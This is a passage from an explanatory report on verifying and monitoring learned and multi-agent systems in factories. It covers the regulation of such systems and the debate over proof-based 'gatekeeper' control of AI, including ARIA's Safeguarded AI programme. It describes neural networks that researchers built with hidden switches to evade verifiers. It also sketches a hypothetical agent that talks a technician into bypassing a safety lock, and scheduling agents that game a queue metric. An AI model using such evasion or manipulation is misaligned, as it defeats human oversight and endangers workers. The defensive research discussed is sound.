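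The researchers tested five such networks with established verifiers in ten set-ups, including several versions of β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the winner of the 2026 competition. All ten caught the version that reacts to group size, but all ten missed the switch that depends on precision and the best-hidden of the switches that depend on order. The verifiers correctly bounded the outputs of the exact network, but the assumption that the deployed network computes the same function was false.

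Szász and colleagues report no accident caused by this gap, and they designed their networks to deceive. The best-hidden switch did not come on in any of the eight computing environments they tried. In an ordinary network, rounding typically changes the output only slightly, which matters mainly if the output is already close to the limit in the proof. But they also cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who found inputs that a network misclassifies merely because a computer adds the numbers in a different order.

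The more serious risk for a factory is probably a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. A proof of robustness would not rule out a hidden switch, and the network could pass every test on the engineers' computers and then fail on the machine.

Engineers can close the gap by making the deployed computer always add in the same known order. The verifier can then follow that order and the computer's rounding rules, so its bounds will cover the real outputs. Engineers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of decimal places and the rounding error has a known limit. Both methods are more practical for a small controller on one processor than for a camera network on a graphics card. The first method also requires engineers to repeat the verification whenever they replace the processor or update its software.

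### A kernel with a published list of assumptions

Some developers state such conditions before anything goes wrong. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the developers of the seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C code, have proved that the code does only what its specification allows. They have also proved that no program can gain more access than the stated policy gives it or change data the policy does not let it change. An engineer could therefore run a learned scheduling agent and a safety controller on the same computer and know that the agent cannot overwrite the controller's data.

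Most of the entries in seL4's list of assumptions have an obvious counterpart on a factory computer:

| What the proofs take for granted | How it could fail in a plant |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct (on ARM processors) | A mistake in these lines corrupts a program's data when the kernel takes over |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions | A computer overheats in a closed cabinet |
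| The kernel manages the processor's fast memory correctly | The processor uses an outdated copy of a value |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state | A fault in this code leaves a wrong setting in memory |
| No other device writes to memory in a harmful way | A network card with a faulty driver overwrites part of the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | A program infers a secret from how long another program takes |

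Another assumption concerns the memory that the kernel itself uses. The developers prove certain conditions for it, but readers have to trust that no conditions are missing. The developers list seven assumptions in all, compared with an average of four in the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed.

The developers acknowledge that the assumption about leaks is false. It affects only the proof that secrets stay secret, and they limit that proof's claim to channels in the model, which exclude timing. This handles the failed assumption well, because the narrower claim is true.

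On some processors, the seL4 project also uses automatic tools to prove that the machine instructions match the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as most software proofs require. But the project points out that not every property has been proved for every platform and configuration, so a buyer has to check which proofs apply to the version in use.

### A helicopter with hostile software on board

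The kernel was also tested under unusually demanding conditions outside the laboratory. The US defence research agency DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers to test the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team broke into the original software within an hour. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

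Boeing's engineers then rebuilt much of the software with tools from the research programme. One computer communicates with the ground and sends instructions to a second, which flies the helicopter. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes how the engineers installed seL4 on the first computer with two separate compartments, one for the critical software and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The red team received full control of the camera compartment, as if it had already broken in.

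In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect its safe operation, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. The red team had all the source code, design documents and analysis results, but Cofer and colleagues report that it found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of the helicopter, or in a smaller quadcopter that the programme had also rebuilt.

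This is strong evidence, because the attackers could look for false assumptions as well as programming errors. But a search can miss attacks, and the red team itself reported resilience against "most forms of attack". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* later called the quadcopter's software "unhackable" after hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to break it. Neither a failed attempt nor a proof that depends on assumptions is enough to show that software is unhackable.

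The engineers had also excluded some attacks from the start. An attacker can always jam the radio link, and the helicopter has to obey anyone who has taken over an authorised user's identity. The computer that flies the helicopter ran an unverified commercial operating system. The engineers accepted this because the first computer shields the flight computer from the outside world.

No theorem covers the helicopter as a whole. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the link between the kernel proofs and the security analysis of the complete system remains informal. The proofs also concern who can send commands and change data, so they would not show that an authorised flight plan avoids a hill.

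The most important limitation for autonomous production is that the method works best when dividing the system into compartments already guarantees the desired property. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* predicts diminishing returns if that division changes during operation, or if the property depends on too many trusted components. The method is well suited to isolating a camera program from a safety controller, but less suited to a production hall where agents constantly form new connections, unless a fixed part of the system controls which connections they can make.

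### How people found the failures

In *SoK*, a review of how cyber-physical systems withstand faults, Bulusu (2025) lists mismatches between formal models and the software on the device as one of four recurring gaps in the field. This is one researcher's judgement, and the cases here cannot show how common such mismatches are, because they were not drawn at random from all verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues chose three research prototypes, Szász and colleagues built networks that were meant to fail, and DARPA picked the helicopter to demonstrate its programme.

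None of the systems was a factory, and none combined learning with interaction between agents. The servers interacted without learning, and the car that did learn drove alone.

| Case | Assumption that failed | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi, after a crash | The interface code always restores the stored data | Researchers reviewed the code and simulated crashes and disk errors |
| Verdi, with a slow server | There is always enough memory | Researchers tested recovery after a long absence |
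| Chapar | The network delivers each message exactly once | Researchers duplicated and dropped messages |
| IronFleet's specification | The formal property includes everything users expect | Researchers disabled a protection and ran the verifier again |
| IronFleet's tools | A report of success means that the prover finished | The prover crashed and the tools still reported success |
| Racing car | Each laser ray returns the distance to the nearest wall | Researchers drove the car and examined the scans from its crashes |
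| Digit-recognising networks | The deployed computer calculates what the verifier analysed | Researchers built networks that react to the difference |
| seL4's proof about secrets | The model contains every channel for leaks | The developers knew and said so |
| Unmanned Little Bird | None that the red team found in the rebuilt parts | Attackers with full access to the design searched for weaknesses |

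## Watching and weakening the assumptions during operation

People discovered most of those failed assumptions through tests, code reviews or crashes. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a property or an assumption still holds, so it can catch some of the same mismatches. Engineers can also reduce what a proof depends on by letting a simple controller overrule a learned one or by proving a weaker property.

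### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A monitor for the safety property itself is easy to write but often useless, because it detects a violation, such as a tank overflowing, only after it has happened. Ordinary software can often stop at an error and try something else, but as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, a physical system cannot go back in time.

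In *ModelPlex* (2016), the same researchers use a water tank to show what to monitor instead. A controller measures the level *x* at least every *ε* seconds and then sets the net inflow *f*, which is negative when the tank is draining. If the tank holds at most *m* litres, the model allows any inflow from −1 litre per second up to

(*m* − *x*)/*ε*

because even the highest permitted inflow only just fills the tank before the controller's next turn. For a 10-litre tank that contains 9.6 litres, with a measurement every half second, the limit is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 litres per second.

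Once they have proved that this model never overflows, engineers derive a monitor from it as follows:

1. They write the question "Can the model get from the previous measurements to the current ones?" as a logical formula.
2. Before the system starts operating, a theorem prover replaces this formula with plain arithmetic that implies it.
3. During operation, the monitor puts each new pair of measurements into the arithmetic. If the result is true, the proof covers the step that has just happened.

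For the tank, the arithmetic requires that the inflow was within its limits, that the new level equals the old level plus inflow times elapsed time, that no more than *ε* seconds have passed, and that the level is never negative. ModelPlex uses this approach to build three monitors:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Each command, before it takes effect | A learned controller requests 1 litre per second. The limit is 0.8, so a verified command replaces the request |
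| Model monitor | Each completed step | An inflow of 0.4 for half a second should add 0.2 litres, but the level has risen by 0.3. A valve may be faulty |
| Prediction monitor | Each command, with an allowance for errors in the model | The real inflow may exceed the command by 0.1, so the limit falls from 0.8 to 0.7 |

The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. If the prediction monitor approved the last command and the deviation stayed within the allowance, the tank cannot have overflowed in the meantime. The model monitor also needs some tolerance for effects that the model leaves out, such as disturbances in the pipes. Frequent alarms are a sign that engineers should revise the model.

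In their later paper, Mitsch and Platzer extend the method to inaccurate sensors and actuators. They prove that the system stays safe if a fallback replaces a bad command before it takes effect. For deviations in the physics, their theorem requires the fallback to begin when the deviation begins, which is earlier than a real monitor could detect it.

The method therefore assumes a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, frequent enough measurements, and a safe fallback. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without the limit. The monitor's code need not also be assumed correct. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware.

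Such monitors can also check assumptions about other agents. In the two-machine line that overloaded itself, each machine's load test assumed steady deliveries from the other. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever machine B has passed on no type 2 part for three hours. The alarm would go off early in the first 150-hour swing, and the machines could then switch to giving priority to first steps, which keeps the queues bounded.

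### A simple controller that can overrule the learned one

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with an older design called the simplex architecture. A simplex system has a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, and a safe controller that is simple enough to verify. A monitor switches control of the machine between them. The safe controller can be slow and clumsy because it only has to keep the machine safe.

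Suppose a driverless vehicle travels towards a rack at its top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its braking distance is

*v*²/(2*a*) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, the vehicle travels another 0.4 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs 2.4 metres to stop. At this speed, every position at least 2.4 metres from the rack is in the safe set, meaning the safe controller can still brake in time to avoid a collision.

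The monitor has to act before the vehicle leaves this set. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers 0.2 metres between checks. At 2.7 metres from the rack, the learned controller may continue, because the vehicle will be 2.5 metres away at the next check. At 2.5 metres the monitor has to hand over control, because the next check, at 2.3 metres, would be too late. The vehicle then stops 10 centimetres from the rack.

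A shield is a gentler version that corrects individual actions instead of replacing the controller. At a distance *d*, the shield for this vehicle could reduce any speed command to the highest *v* that satisfies

*v*²/2 + 0.2*v* ≤ *d*

One metre from the rack, the vehicle could still move at 1.2 metres per second. The region in which the learned component may act freely is often called a safety envelope.

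The proof no longer depends on assumptions about the neural network, but it does depend on one about the brakes. If spilled oil halves the braking force, a vehicle that starts braking 2.4 metres from the rack hits it at 1.4 metres per second.

The proof also assumes that the rack does not move. If two such vehicles drive towards each other and each brakes when the other is 2.4 metres away, they collide at about 1.5 metres per second each, because together they need 4.8 metres to stop. An envelope for one agent therefore needs a contract that covers the others. If the vehicles brake at 4.8 metres instead, they stop in time, but in a narrow aisle they might then block each other forever. Because envelopes only prevent collisions, a separate mechanism has to ensure that parts keep moving.

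People also move, so a robot's shield has to recalculate constantly. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, includes such a shield. At every time step, the shield adds a failsafe trajectory, a path to a safe state, to the robot's planned motion. It then checks the result by calculating the regions that the robot and the person could reach. If the check succeeds, the robot carries out the new motion; otherwise it follows the last trajectory that passed. As long as the first check succeeds, the robot always has a verified way to stop.

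By default, this shield stops the robot before a collision, which makes it impossible to hand a tool to someone. For handovers, it uses another mode that limits the power and force of contact.

*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) demonstrated a similar method that generates safe motions in real time for up to four robot arms in simulation, and transferred it to a real industrial robot.

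### An envelope for a robot arm in production

*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a broader envelope that the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed for the Japanese company Hitachi. A simulated arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in different ways. The institute trained the arm's motion planner with reinforcement learning, which gives no guarantee about the planner's output.

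The engineers started from a general list of AI risk factors, analysed how each could affect the arm, and chose a countermeasure for each one that mattered. The countermeasures protect, monitor or check the planner while it runs, and together they form the envelope.

The partners then simulated 10,000 scenarios and recorded how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed its task. They report that every countermeasure improved safety and that the combination worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely without it, but the partners considered the loss of productivity acceptable. Their project page gives no percentages for either result, so outsiders cannot judge this trade-off from it. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), a conference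 paper by researchers from the two organisations, also reports that such measures were effective in simulation.

Even if no accidents had occurred in 10,000 independent scenarios, that would have given only 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a worker who approaches the arm 100 times a day would still have an accident about once a month. The limit also applies only to workers who behave like the simulated ones.

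### Monitoring the assumptions themselves

An envelope is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Separate monitors can check some of these assumptions, including the "no distribution shift" condition from Li and colleagues.

Suppose 5% of the images used to calibrate a camera system were very dark. The monitor takes one image per minute, because consecutive frames are too similar to count as independent evidence. If that share has not changed, about 10 of the 200 images taken in 200 minutes should be dark. The monitor raises an alarm if 20 or more are, which would happen by chance in about one test in 375. A hall with 50 cameras, each tested seven times a day, would average almost one false alarm a day.

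If the true share of dark images doubles to 10%, one test detects the change only slightly more than half the time. The test takes more than three hours, and someone could get hurt in that time. A lower alarm threshold would catch more shifts but cause more false alarms. The test also cannot detect a new kind of glove that leaves the brightness unchanged, so engineers have to guess in advance which features of the data might shift.

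Monitors for more specific requirements have worked in trials. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes one that checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. In another project, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, and the monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. On physical hardware, the engineers also found gaps in requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

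Some assumptions cannot be monitored directly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives as examples properties that depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and properties that take too long to evaluate. Engineers can often use tests to set an alarm threshold instead, but the paper stresses that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee.

With several monitors, engineers need to know how much confidence they can have when all of them are silent. Suppose an assumption is false in 1% of checks, its monitor detects 90% of these failures, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks in which the assumption holds. The probability that the assumption is false although the monitor is silent is then

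0.01 × 0.1/(0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

If twenty independent assumptions have such monitors and no alarm goes off, the chance that at least one assumption is false falls from about 18% to 2%. But in about 15% of checks, an alarm goes off even though every assumption holds.

The 2% is too optimistic if the failures are related. A dirty lens can make the camera miss a person and also blind the monitor that checks the camera. The figure also depends on how often monitors miss a failure, which engineers can estimate only from failures they have seen or caused. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends keeping proofs, statistics and field observations apart instead of merging them into a single confidence score. This makes sense for a claim about a whole factory, but a combined figure for a group of similar monitors can still help decide when a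 vehicle should slow down.

### Proving what an agent will choose

Another way to need fewer assumptions is to prove less. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the property that nothing bad ever happens with a property about the agent's beliefs:

*G not(bad)* becomes *G B(not bad)*

Here *G* again means "at every moment", and *B* means "the agent believes that". The agent must never deliberately choose something it believes is unsafe.

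The method is for agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. An agent for a driverless vehicle might receive three yes-or-no perceptions: "person in the aisle", "aisle clear" and "load secured". At every step, the model checker gives the agent all eight combinations, including contradictory ones, and checks what it chooses. Nobody has to model the hall, because the result holds whatever the agent perceives. The checker can analyse the agent's program instead of a model, though this is much slower. Dennis and colleagues applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control.

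Dennis and colleagues explain their formula as meaning that the agent never believes something bad is happening, but the formula is stronger because it requires the agent to believe that all is well. An agent with a dead camera has no belief about the aisle, so it would satisfy the explanation and fail the formula. The formula is the better requirement, but an agent that wrongly believes the aisle is clear satisfies both.

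To say something about the hall, engineers have to combine the proof with other evidence:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent always chooses to stop when it believes somebody is in the aisle | Proof about the agent's program |
| When somebody enters the aisle, the agent believes it within 0.2 seconds | Sensor tests and monitoring |
| When the agent chooses to stop, the vehicle stops within 2 metres | Brake tests |

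Together, these statements imply that, at 2 metres per second, there will be no collision with a person who steps into the aisle at least 2.4 metres ahead and stands still. The proof covers only the top row, but it makes the other two rows explicit. After an accident, it also lets investigators concentrate on the agent's beliefs and the brakes. A neural network that turns images directly into movements has no list of beliefs to check, so the method suits rule-based agents like the DaimlerChrysler workpieces better than the newest robots.

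### When the monitor or the fallback fails

A sceptic could object that a monitor also relies on a sensor. Engineers might add a second monitor to check that sensor, but the second monitor would depend on measurements too. If a monitor uses the same sensor as the controller, it may share the controller's errors. In the corridor where the verified racing cars crashed, a monitor that used only the car's laser readings could have missed the same walls.

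The fallback can fail too. Most designs assume that stopping is safe, which is often true in a factory. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) accepts a resting robot as safe only where nothing else is moving, and some processes cannot simply stop:

- A crane trolley that travels at 1 metre per second and stops dead leaves a load on a 5-metre rope swinging about 0.7 metres past it.
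- A magnetic gripper that loses power drops its part.
- A chemical reaction that produces heat continues to do so after the pumps stop, so the fallback has to keep the cooling on.

In such cases, the fallback needs its own design and its own proof.

No number of monitors removes the last assumption, as the objection says, but engineers can choose what that assumption is. A light curtain can cut a robot's power through its own wiring, and a spring can close the brake when the power fails. Engineers then assume that an interrupted beam opens a switch and that the spring closes the brake, instead of assuming that the network recognises every person. A technician can test the first two assumptions every morning with a rod and a tape measure, which is easier than testing the one about the network.

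Such protection helps most if it fails independently of the learned system. Suppose a camera network misses one person in 1,000 and the curtain misses one in 100,000. If these failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million entries. But if a forklift can knock both out of position, and this makes both miss one person in a million, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely. Mounting them separately would then prevent more joint failures than improving the network.

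### Safety cases and standards

Engineers often give certifiers a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certifiers seldom receive a single proof that covers everything. The three statements about the vehicle could form part of a safety case, each with its own evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how engineers prepared one for a drone that inspects mines and must find its own way back if it loses its signal. They combined an analysis of hazards, such as collisions and explosions, with safety requirements, laboratory experiments and simulation.

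A safety case can become out of date when agents learn or machines change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes continuous assurance cases, in which data from operation can strengthen or invalidate each claim. For example, a distribution shift might invalidate the tests behind an alarm threshold without immediately making the machine unsafe. The paper lists the rules for such updates as an open problem. For robots that adapt themselves, Fraunhofer IFF's *Reliable adaptable robotics for industry* describes an EU project that tests each modification on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the factory, before applying it to the real one.

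Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system, such as an emergency stop, working correctly. It is difficult to ensure for learned components. The German occupational safety body KAN (2021) explained that training data contain only some of the possible inputs, so nobody can reliably rule out a wrong decision later in the machine's life.

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It describes architectures that protect a system from its AI component, and Fraunhofer IKS presents its envelope as an implementation of this idea. Because the document is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a manufacturer could certify against. ISO and IEC have planned a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as its successor.

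### The EU's new machinery rules

Legal requirements are closer. The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006 without a transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). It covers machine learning in two ways:

- An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning, as well as machines that contain such systems. The manufacturer's own assessment is not enough.
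- A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within defined limits however it changes during operation.

Gowling WLG interprets the assessment rule as covering any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions. But the rule's wording about evolving behaviour leaves some doubt about whether it covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze.

A factory owner, or anyone else, who substantially changes a machine's use or how dangerous it is also counts as its manufacturer and has to repeat the conformity procedure, according to the Cypriot labour inspectorate's notice in Politis, *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. (The notice gives the starting date as 14 January, which was the date in the regulation before a correction.) In matrix production, where machines and tasks change often, owners could frequently have to check whether this rule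 applies to them.

The EU has changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that machines with AI components now have to meet only their sector's safety rules, and no longer the AI Act's parallel requirements. National Law Review does not mention this exemption and lists machinery among the products whose AI Act deadline has moved to 2 August 2028.

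The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves a gap. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, and until then manufacturers have no equivalent duties on matters such as data governance. Despite this gap, the rule that a learning machine must stay within defined limits still applies.

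That rule closely matches what a safety envelope does. If a fixed, verified controller enforces the limits, a manufacturer can show that they hold without predicting what the machine will learn. The learned component might then not count as a safety component, which would probably exempt it from the mandatory assessment. In that case, the law would give manufacturers a commercial reason to keep safety functions out of learned components.

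## The dispute over how far proofs can secure AI in the physical world

Some researchers want to use proofs to keep AI systems of every kind within safe limits, including systems far more capable than a factory robot. Critics, including people who build verification tools, doubt that proofs can cover so much of the physical world.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model. If a proof is out of reach, the verifier may instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The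 AI system's output takes effect only after the verifier has approved it, so the system can remain a black box.

In outline this is ordinary formal verification, but the proposed uses are much broader, ranging from code translation to household robots, medical diagnosis and climate stabilisation.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak for such systems. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, they say, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The test is weaker still because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing it.

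They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers rely on estimated loads and generous safety margins.

### Can a cautious model be both true and useful?

The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, if possible by over-approximation, which means allowing for more than can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check, so nobody has to predict what a particular person will do.

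Critics object that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules that a computer could use to derive what a real object will do. They add that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to apply such rules. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories of physics are probably completely accurate within certain domains, including everything relevant to today's AI systems.

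Both sides can be right. The laws of physics may be complete, but no one can use them to calculate how well a rubber wheel grips a dusty floor, so engineers measure the grip. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on the state of human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow for uncertainty.

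For an engineer, it matters more how much a cautious model costs. Suppose a driverless vehicle must always be able to stop within *d* = 1 metre. If only the friction between its wheels and the floor limits its braking, its highest safe speed is

*v* = √(2*μgd*)

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. On a dry floor with *μ* = 0.5, this gives 3.1 metres per second. If engineers cannot rule out spilled oil and assume *μ* = 0.05, it gives 1 metre per second. Allowing for a floor ten times as slippery costs about two thirds of the speed, but the vehicle is still useful.

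Over-approximation works for the vehicle because the worst case is mild enough to plan for, but it fails for a machine that makes DNA to order. No one can calculate everything that an unfamiliar sequence might do in a human body, so a cautious model cannot rule out a disaster, and the machine would refuse every unfamiliar order. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, discusses a proposal to make such machines prove that their products are safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

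Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about complexity partly by including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times per second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee for a whole shift holds with 75% probability. Raising this to 99% requires an *ε* of about one in 29 million.

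Engineers could show this with 95% confidence by monitoring about 300 shifts without a single deviation from the model, assuming that deviations are independent. That would take roughly a year for a cell that runs one shift a day. It is feasible if the cell stays the same all year, but not if its agents learn every night.

They also answer that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works and can be adjusted along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. For example, a burglar can plan a break-in after finding one unlocked window, but proving that the building is secure requires knowing about all its windows.

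Proponents of formal verification argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Formal modeling and threat modeling largely overlap in a small system. Trying to state exactly what a proof about two robot arms assumes raises questions about worn brakes, jammed switches and network intruders, which a threat model should also cover. A formal model of something as broad as a chatbot's effect on its users would take far more work than a threat model and might not reveal any more dangers.

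### Writing down what counts as harm

Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, such as requiring a machine to avoid collisions or stay within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing specifications is much harder in open-ended settings. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

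A substitute that is easier to measure than the original goal may stop reflecting that goal once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a factory limits the queue at each station to five parts because long queues used to indicate production problems. Scheduling agents that learn to maximise output could meet this limit by leaving parts on driverless vehicles, which would then block the aisles and disrupt production despite the short queues.

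When the specification is learned from people's behaviour, most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, even in unlimited amounts. The learned specification is also usually hard to interpret.

The best answer from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a specification can describe conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. It should also be possible to satisfy completely, so that the AI system has no reason to keep pushing for more. A specification could, for instance, require "at least 40 parts per hour" rather than "as many parts as possible". They also expect AI to help by finding cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. For example, the rule "the arm stops when a person is within a metre" would prevent the arm from handing a tool to a worker, while "the arm never hits anyone at more than 0.25 metres per second" would allow it. Engineers still have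 to decide which rule they want, but they can do so before an accident.

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the property people care about, the specification, the program and reality. He considers the gaps between successive levels a substantial difficulty for all formal methods. His own library skips the specification and tests programs against properties, mostly with random inputs, so it avoids one gap but lacks the coverage of a proof.

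Much of the dispute about specifications disappears once it is clear which claim each side means. Dalrymple and colleagues make both narrow and broad claims about DNA synthesis. They want machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires little more than comparing each order with a list. They also want an AI agent that can verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a limit, which would require a model of biology. The same contrast exists for other machines:

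| System | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser | It never makes a sequence on a given list | It never makes a sequence that could harm people |
| Driverless vehicle | It stops within 1 metre if the friction is at least 0.05 | It never contributes to an accident |
| Scheduling agent | It never sends a machine more than ten jobs per hour | It never causes a shortage anywhere in the supply chain |
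| Firewall | It lets through only the messages that its rules allow | Attackers cannot disrupt the plant |

The critics' arguments are strong against the broad claims on the right but hardly affect those on the left. The factual disagreement is over whether science and AI will make the broad claims provable in time to matter.

### What a proof about one machine says about a general agent

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools to analyse usefully. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters. Size is a good objection to proving things about the network itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid it by checking the network's outputs instead.

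A harder objection to answer is that a proof about one machine covers only what passes through that machine, while a general agent can cause harm in many ways. An agent that can send messages could get around even the physical lock on the two-arm station by telling a technician that a part is stuck and asking her to bypass the lock.

Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a remedy proposed by two of the co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, in which engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors that have proofs based on physics and reveal any tampering, then combine these into larger systems.

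Defenders of this approach also point out that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so theorems about arbitrary programs are no obstacle. This reply is strong for a factory, where agents can move things only through a limited number of motors and valves, each of which can have its own verified limit. It is much weaker for an agent on the open internet, because its designers don't control the systems it can reach.

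Some people hope that verified software could make general AI unnecessary. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can replace general AI, because he doesn't expect explicit programs to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks someone could easily turn a restricted tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next robot command and carrying that command out.

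Both sides favour using a range of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues include a runtime monitor and a backup system in case the world model is wrong, and Hatfield-Dodds includes formal verification.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important areas and describes it as a way to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as moving data out of a system without permission. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation.

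### The Safeguarded AI programme

Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a large attempt to put these ideas into practice, led at first by Dalrymple. According to ARIA (2025), the original plan was for a "gatekeeper" to control other AI agents using a formal world model and safety specifications. Planned applications included energy, transport, healthcare and supply chains.

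ARIA has changed its plan considerably. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the money was meant to produce would probably soon exist anyway.

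In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the change. Timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The £18 million went to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann, now the programme's director, wants to reach other areas as the tools mature, including supply chains and industrial processes.

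According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme is inviting teams to build security software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5–3.5 million per team and gives the next deadline as 31 October 2026.

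In an earlier document for applicants, ARIA argued that if a program provably stays within its specified behaviour, an attacker has nothing left to find. A footnote excludes attacks that deceive people, incorrect configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a secret that leaks through a device's power consumption. A factory has to deal with all of these problems, although excluding them is reasonable for a firewall.

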